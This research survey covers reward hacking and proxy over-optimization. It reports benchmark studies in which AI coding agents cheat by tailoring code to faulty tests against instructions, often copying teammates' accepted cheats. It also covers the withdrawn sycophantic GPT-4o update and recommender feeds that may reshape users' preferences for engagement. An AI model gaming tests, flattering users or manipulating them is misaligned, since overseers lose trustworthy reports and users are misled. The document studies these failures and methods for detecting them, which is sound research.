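These figures aren't directly comparable. AISI counted both successful and failed attempts, while Kouremetis's 37.1% is a share of successful runs only. Detection methods also differ. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants known shortcuts in tasks so that software can record when a model takes one. The resulting count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but may miss others that a model finds.

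Comparisons within a single test are safer, and they show large differences between models. In Gray Swan's test, Faisal reports 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. The estimates are rough (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but sampling error can't explain a gap as large as the one between Opus 5.5 and Grok.

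Differences in ability don't explain the variation in cheating well either. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest models on the market and cheated least. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, though five models from two developers are too few to rule one out. AISI concluded that the techniques used to train a model, including those meant to make it well behaved, matter a great deal.

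The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts. The 13 models tested exploited them at rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, exploited the shortcuts much more often than the closely related V3 did on identical tasks. So the way a developer rewards a model can encourage cheating. Some other models that also went through reinforcement learning had low rates, which suggests that training can discourage cheating too.

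### Cheating among teammates

If models cheated simply to optimize the written score, a model that saw how to cheat and had a reason to should behave the same way alone and with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a single session with a model, and about 80% of them used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

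The agents had to solve programming problems. One of the tests they could see had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the test inputs or tamper with the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules. A detection program flagged suspicious code, and language models that were not told the experimental condition checked the flagged code.

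When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced most of the difference to a sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it. Information about how their work would be graded therefore affected the agents' behavior considerably.

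In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The groups may have differed in other ways, since a problem that led one agent to cheat could also lead its teammates to cheat. In a more reliable controlled experiment, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra.

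Vaid thinks the agents mainly took acceptance as permission. They often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, and copying fell from 96% to 68% when they were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. But an agent can also infer from an "accepted" label what the grader will reward, so an agent pursuing acceptance for its own sake would react in much the same way. The labels alone therefore don't show whether the agents were deferring to the group or pursuing the score.

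Rejected cheats are more informative. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) also cheated. The rejections should have deterred agents that were looking for permission or wanted their work accepted. The 59 may have imitated working code because it was in front of them, or they may have wanted the visible test to pass whatever the reviewer thought. The second explanation is harder to reconcile with the 7% cheating rate among agents working alone, because a model that can solve hard programming problems hardly needs a teammate to show it how to return an expected answer.

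Some of the tendency to cheat did not carry over to a new session. Vaid gave agents a second problem and a record with nothing in it. The cheating rate was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat the first time, and 32% among those that had seen no earlier submissions at all. When a fresh session took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the extra cheating depended on what the model had just read and done. A fixed aim of maximizing the score would not come and go like this, although the text might affect how strongly the model acted on it.

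Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had noticed the problem. These results may not extend to other settings or other Claude models. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These cases fit the claim that AI systems often score well on the task as written, and AISI's impossible task and Vaid's acceptance sentence add some evidence of as-if pursuit. The cases fit less well with the idea that every capable model optimizes whatever score it encounters, because the same model can cheat in 7% of runs or in nearly all of them, depending on small changes to its surroundings. Gaming a test also doesn't show that reward is the model's goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can earn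 high reward without representing it.

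## What happens when a proxy is optimized harder

A score can also become a worse measure of what it stands for without anything a tester would call cheating. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward model, the network that grades answers in place of people, had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. A few extra apologies would have done little harm, but the model being trained kept exploiting this, and the run eventually collapsed.

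*Goodhart's law*, which comes from economics, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. In machine learning, *over-optimization* means improving a proxy past the point where it is useful, so that the thing it stands for gets worse. Suppose a grader favors long answers because the longer ones in its training data were usually better. The highest-scoring of three ordinary answers will probably be the most thorough, but the highest-scoring of a million may just have the most padding. Users may therefore be better off with a system that can search through only three answers, even though it is a weaker optimizer.

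### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its labels. They then optimized a language model's answers to score highly on a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

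They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the new policy π and the starting policy π₀ give to each answer y:

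KL = sum over all y of π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

If the starting model says yes half the time and the new one says yes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2 = 0.37. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting model followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b · d)

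reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b · ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast the answers improve at first, and b how strongly over-optimization pulls them down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. The values a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen only for illustration, give this table:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True gain |
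|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Six samples give three quarters of the possible gain. Beyond 147, extra samples make the chosen answer worse, although it stays better than the starting model's typical answer until the number of samples reaches 24 million. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term reward hacking only when the optimized policy does worse than a baseline policy. If the starting model is the baseline, the term applies only above 24 million samples, past the last row of the table.

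Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The last row of the table is far outside that range.

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model's parameters. The same model writes the answers whether n is small or large, so it can't have begun to pursue the proxy as n increased. Over-optimization therefore requires only a process that selects by the proxy, and observing it is weak evidence that a trained system has the proxy as its goal.

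Random errors in the grader do not explain the decline. Suppose the score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and measured from their averages. Then

expected quality = score · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is 1 point better than average. Half the apparent gain is error in the proxy, but a higher score still means a better answer. Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality.

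Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. The size of the language model hardly affected this. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want.

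The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data. It used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, optimizing an incomplete objective for long enough always leaves people worse off. In the paper's model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. A robot is given a fixed proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and maximizes it.

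If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on the proxy. This might not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. The main theorem also assumes that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or bad, typically because of diminishing benefits and rising costs. Under this assumption, for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes people below it, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

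The paper's example is a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only the first two. Optimization might first move the feed to 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, which is the highest possible. If it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the feed ends at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

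The theorem describes the end of the process and can't be used to predict when further optimization starts to make people worse off. It also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the guaranteed loss disappears if the robot leaves the attributes that the proxy omits unchanged. People can also keep gaining by updating the proxy regularly, if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough.

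A simplified proxy would be safe under any amount of optimization if raising it could never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy *unhackable*. Say a robot has three rooms to clean, each worth 1 to its owner, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

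The first proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both measures, while cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable proxies that meet neither condition.

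This is a very strict standard, as they acknowledge. A proxy fails it by ranking just one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach either policy. The result rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't mean that a particular proxy will do harm.

### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more harm when they optimize a flawed proxy. They built nine flawed proxies for simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood-sugar control, and for the video game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained networks of very different sizes. In some settings they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four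 of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different strategy.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which scored higher on average speed but served the drivers worse. For example, if nine cars are traveling at 30 meters per second and a tenth merges, slowing everyone to 25, the average speed is 25. If the tenth car stays on the ramp instead, the average is 27, even though that car never completes its journey.

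An engineer who tested only the small networks would have had little warning. But the other four proxies did no such harm, and in Riverraid the larger networks flew better and earned more true reward. The COVID result depends on what counts as the true reward. The larger network imposed restrictions early and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It did worse only because the researchers' true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a crisis.

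Gao and colleagues found that the size of the language model hardly mattered, which seems to conflict with these results. But they compared two models, one five times the size of the other, while Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of a hundred or more. An agent that controls traffic also has strategies, such as blocking a ramp, that are unavailable to a model writing single answers.

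### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

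The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating the causes.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but no test before launch specifically measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and finished the release on April 25. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

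OpenAI changed the mix of rewards and did not report optimizing the old mix for longer, so this case differs from moving further along one of Gao's curves. It is still a real example of a proxy improving while quality fell. It also shows why such a failure can be hard to notice. The trial with users relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so people who enjoy flattery will give it a thumbs-up in both training and the test.

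Small rewards can have odd side effects too. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced its models' fondness for goblins to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality that accidentally favored creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a third came from outside it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but that GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

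### Over-optimization in current training

Many developers now grade open-ended answers with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. At regular intervals, they checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met against a reference panel of three leading models from different companies, and calculated the share that all three rejected.

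With the weak grader, the share of rejected criteria rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. Two larger versions of the model showed the same pattern with the weak grader, which agrees with Gao's result on model size.

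The rubric's own flaws remained even with a better grader. For the medical model trained with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. This looks like a small-scale case of the omitted-values theorem, though Mahmoud and colleagues note that they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the result. The panel consists of language models, which may share blind spots, and the researchers ran each setup only once.

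The decline can come much sooner. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model learned to answer legal questions under a flawed reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. Of 320 test questions, the model answered 141 correctly before training but incorrectly by the end, and only 4 showed the reverse. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

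### Finding the turning point

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the turning point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain over the starting model is at most about

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly ln(pM), further optimization can't raise this ceiling and may do harm. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the useful limit on K by only ln 100, or about 4.6.

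Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the best achievable gains closely. A developer can use it to predict how the best achievable gain changes as the data grow, but not to calculate that gain for a real task, because p is a theoretical quantity that nobody can simply look up. In the experiments, the researchers located each peak using the gold model.

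Developers can instead watch for the turn during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge would shift all of that judge's scores equally, so it could not make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops a run after several consecutive drops in an evaluation score and keeps the best saved version. In simulations, this method caught 99% of the over-optimized runs, and 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimized. It detects over-optimization only after the score has begun to fall.

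The second measure has to track answer quality well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) shows that when a model is trained directly on preference pairs, the version with the lowest loss on held-out data does not write the best answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found a more useful signal. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the model improved. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas with the weak grader the training score kept rising until the end or nearly so.

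*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can predict the point at which optimizing a proxy further will make results worse, because developers can't fully describe how the proxy differs from what they want. It concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization and is otherwise liable to end in an irreversible loss of control. Research on current training supports the premise, since even the best methods detect the decline only as it happens or afterwards. But the conclusion doesn't follow from this alone, because a developer who notices a decline can usually go back to a saved version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The damage becomes irreversible only if nobody notices in time or if the system can prevent the correction.

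## Recommender systems and the click objective

Restoring an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, may not undo changes in the people who used it. Stuart Russell argues that social media feeds already change their users to get more clicks. These feeds have become the best-known example of a narrow AI system said to pursue a fixed objective at people's expense.

### Russell's claim

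In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a feed algorithm designed to maximize click-through, the probability that users click on the items they see. He says that the algorithm learns to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, because it can then show them items they are more likely to click. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism, but he still expects the algorithms to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective."

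The argument works only if users' tastes are strong and easy to serve. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks.

It also combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Ranking by engagement (clicks, likes, comments, viewing time) promotes content that users do not endorse.
- Feeds change users' attitudes.
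- The algorithm changes users because doing so raises its score.

Only the last claim says that a feed pursues its objective by changing people.

### When changing the user pays

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan (2023) explains how most feeds work. Software first narrows the available posts to a few hundred. A trained model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, and the software sorts the posts by these predictions, with adjustments for factors such as variety. The system therefore searches among options, but only among the available posts, and it predicts only the user's next reaction.

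The model learns from records of what users did. Those records already exist before training starts, like the documents in a language model's pretraining, so training doesn't reward the model for making users easier to predict. Reinforcement learning on clicks over several visits can reward a system for doing that.

Suppose a feed shows one item per visit. The user clicks item A with probability 0.6 every time. The user clicks item B with probability 0.4 at first, but seeing it once creates a taste for it, and the probability rises to 0.9 on later visits. The expected number of clicks is:

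| Visits counted | Always show A | Always show B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A system rewarded only for the current click does best with A, and one rewarded for the total over three visits does best with B. If later visits are discounted, so that each counts for a fraction γ of the one before, B does better over three visits only when γ + γ² is more than 2/3, which requires γ above about 0.46.

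A short-sighted feed can still end up showing B. If it shows B once, perhaps to learn about a new item, the user's click probability rises to 0.9, and from then on B is also the better choice for the next click. The feed then reinforces a change that choosing items only for the next click would not have started. The change could be good or bad, since B could be political outrage or the first episode of a good series.

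Even if changing users would earn a system more clicks, it may not learn to do so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may fail to act on an incentive because of limited data, too little training or low capacity. To discover this strategy, a learner has to connect a click on the third visit with a recommendation on the first, despite everything else that affected the user in between. Clicks are a weak signal for this because, according to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

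### Simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, tested the mechanism on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and users were more likely to choose items that pointed the same way. Users whose tastes were near either of two particular directions chose less randomly, so a feed could serve them more reliably. Users' tastes also tended to drift toward those they expected the feed to satisfy.

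A feed trained by reinforcement learning for long-run engagement moved users strongly toward one region of the circle and produced an average total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted feed. The researchers then scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start. The short-sighted feed scored 1.99 and the long-run feed −0.08, so the items that engaged users at the end would have had almost no value to them at the start.

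The short-sighted feed also pushed users toward the same region, though less strongly. The researchers also tested a penalty on the long-run feed for moving users away from their original tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. With the penalty, the feed's engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21.

These results show that the mechanism can work and that a longer horizon can strengthen it. They provide little evidence about how often it works in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. Other simulations have the same limitation. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes work by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple learner came to polarize simulated users. That simulation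 assumed that seeing opposing views makes people more extreme. Sparr trained agents with rewards designed to encourage shifts in political belief, and stated that the thesis did not aim to prove that such tampering was happening or was even possible with the algorithms of the time.

### Long-run training on real platforms

In 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues wrote that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering moving to long-term metrics and more powerful reinforcement learning. One original motive was to reduce clickbait, which gets a click but then disappoints the user. Several companies have since published live tests of such methods.

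*RecoMind* (2025) compared a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a greedy one-step policy in a test on 40 million users of a video platform. With the reinforcement-learning policy, the number of videos watched was 8.85% higher, and the number watched for at least ten seconds was 15.81% higher. But this policy looked ahead only to the end of a session, which leaves little time to change anyone's tastes.

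Other systems are trained on longer-term outcomes. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a feed trained on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, the method raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. At Pinterest, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranking trained to bring users back to posts they had saved, including up to a week later. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited posts rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has also tested its home feed with rewards for what users do later in their visits.

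So commercial feeds have used the training that Russell's argument requires, at least in live tests. These tests measured users' behavior on the platform, and a feed can improve those measurements by finding items that better fit users' existing tastes or by creating new tastes. In the toy example, a company that saw only the rise from 1.8 to 2.2 clicks could not tell which had happened.

### Content that users do not endorse

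The best evidence on what engagement ranking promotes comes from an audit of Twitter, now X, called *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 806 US users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

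Compared with the latest tweets, those chosen by the ranking expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely answers vary), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 SD. Users said they wanted to see the ranking's tweets slightly more than the latest ones overall (0.06 SD), but wanted to see its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). The claim that engagement ranking promotes content people don't endorse therefore holds here for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole.

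Ranking tweets by what users say they want would not remove all the hostility. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets this way, attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might find better ones.

According to Narayanan, Facebook trained models in early 2021 to recognize posts that users had called "bad for the world" in surveys, and found that such posts were more common among those with a wide reach. Showing them less often made people open the app less, so Facebook used a weaker version of the change.

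There is less evidence for Russell's point about extreme views. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarizes a Twitter experiment on about two million users, in which the ranking favored right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones. The experiment found no evidence that the ranking amplified extreme groups.

### Changes in attitudes

Feeds can change what people think, although the effects are small and depend on the comparison. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and moved opinions on policy and current events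 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, these users became more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other users' opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and that users who left the algorithmic feed kept following the same accounts. This likely explains the difference. It may also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 election, found no effect on political attitudes. However, users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

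Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization, which is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. So X's algorithm changed opinions without producing the polarization that Russell's argument predicts, at least over seven weeks.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for about a week. Reducing exposure to these posts lowered affective polarization by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

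In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 US election. Some moved constructive posts up, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Together they reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 SD, and the gap by about 1.5 points. The researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, which probably made the effect smaller. Participants also reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms.

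A ranking can have such effects without predicting how it will change people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalizing results together increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content. The rankings were based on popularity, so they could promote what people had clicked without such a prediction.

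### Does the score explain the change?

None of these experiments shows that a feed changed its users because the change would bring more clicks. Gauthier and colleagues found higher engagement and different opinions in the same group, but the new opinions may not have caused the extra engagement. The posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so users may have found them more interesting. In April 2023, a few months before the experiment, Twitter ranked each tweet by predicting ten kinds of engagement with it. If X still ranked posts this way in the summer, the shift in opinion was probably a side effect of choosing engaging posts one at a time.

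The results of Stray and colleagues also count against the idea that feeds skillfully maximize the time people spend on them. As outsiders to the companies, they used a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds. Their rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.20, as one would expect if those feeds were already good at holding attention, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes a day. X's algorithm may have been optimizing something other than time, or optimizing time badly.

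Researchers could test this directly with a method like the one Wu and colleagues used on networks playing a guessing game. They would check whether a feed trained on long-run engagement recommends items like B, which lose clicks now but gain them later by changing the user, more often than one trained on immediate clicks. They would then repeat the test with users whose tastes B does not change. If the feed promotes B because of its effect on users, it should stop promoting B to this group. Outsiders can't easily run this test, because platforms keep their models private and, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out, have little reason to let anyone publish proof of manipulation.

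### The company as the optimizer

Some critics of Russell's account argue against looking for an optimizer in the ranking model. Narayanan attributes the effects of social media to interactions among algorithms, designers, users and creators. Facebook's 2018 ranking formula, for example, gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the weight to 1.5. Creators also adapt to such formulas. A former social media producer said that Fox News deliberately posted divisive content to attract comments.

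This larger system can favor changes in users even if every ranking model in it is short-sighted. Suppose engineers try two models on 1,000 users each. The first shows item A, and the second gives more weight to comments and shows item B, which people like to argue about. After three visits, the first model has about 1,800 clicks and the second about 2,200, so the company keeps the second. Its choice depended on later clicks, although neither model took them into account. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning might push feeds toward manipulation in this way, though they do not show that it has happened.

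The pressure is probably weak for slow changes. Narayanan notes that companies can rarely wait six months for a test result, and that so many other changes happen in the meantime that nobody can tell which one drove users away. Companies do run a few long tests, and their results can favor users. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

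If the company's tests are what select for changes in users, making the ranking model more short-sighted will not solve the problem, because the tests will still favor the version that shows B.

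## Whether training on reward makes reward the goal

A company that keeps whichever feed gets more clicks is selecting for clicks, but this alone doesn't give any feed the goal of getting them. Alex Turner makes a similar argument about agents trained on reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). At the time, many people seemed to expect that a very capable agent trained this way would have reward as its goal, almost by definition.

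To make that expectation testable, Turner defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, if a cleaning robot's owner rewards it by pressing a button, a reward optimizer would press the button itself and leave the room dirty rather than clean the room with the button disconnected. The definition concerns only choices, so a robot can meet it without explicitly representing reward or searching for it. A robot that earns high reward by cleaning well may or may not meet the definition, because cleaning and reward come together in ordinary training.

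### What reward does during training

Turner starts from the update rule, by which reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends and enjoys the taste. The brain's learning then strengthens the thoughts that came before the pleasure, such as that the shop was nearby and that it would be fun to go out, making them more likely next time. If the person was not thinking about pleasure beforehand, learning had no such thought to strengthen.

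Turner's essay originally claimed that policy-gradient training strengthens whatever computations came before the reward. He corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general, and now claims only that training strengthens certain actions in certain situations. This still supports his conclusion that a reward signal doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward, but it doesn't rule out that such thoughts are already there. Turner grants that if someone eats pizza because they expect it to feel rewarding, the same learning strengthens that motive.

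Turner disputes the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for high reward. The same reasoning would imply that people's main aim is to pass on their genes, since evolution selected our ancestors for doing so, but that isn't people's main aim. In a maze where the goal is always the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. High reward in training therefore can't by itself favor an agent that wants reward over one that wants to reach red things.

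Some theorems guarantee that a learning method ends with the best possible policy. *Value iteration*, for example, keeps a table of how much future reward each situation can lead to, and repeatedly passes these values back to earlier situations, so a large enough reward in one situation eventually affects choices in all the others. Turner notes that a person who learned this way would cross the world to take cocaine if the drug were rewarding enough. But the guarantee holds only if the method covers every situation, and a real-world agent that tried every action to achieve this would soon destroy itself.

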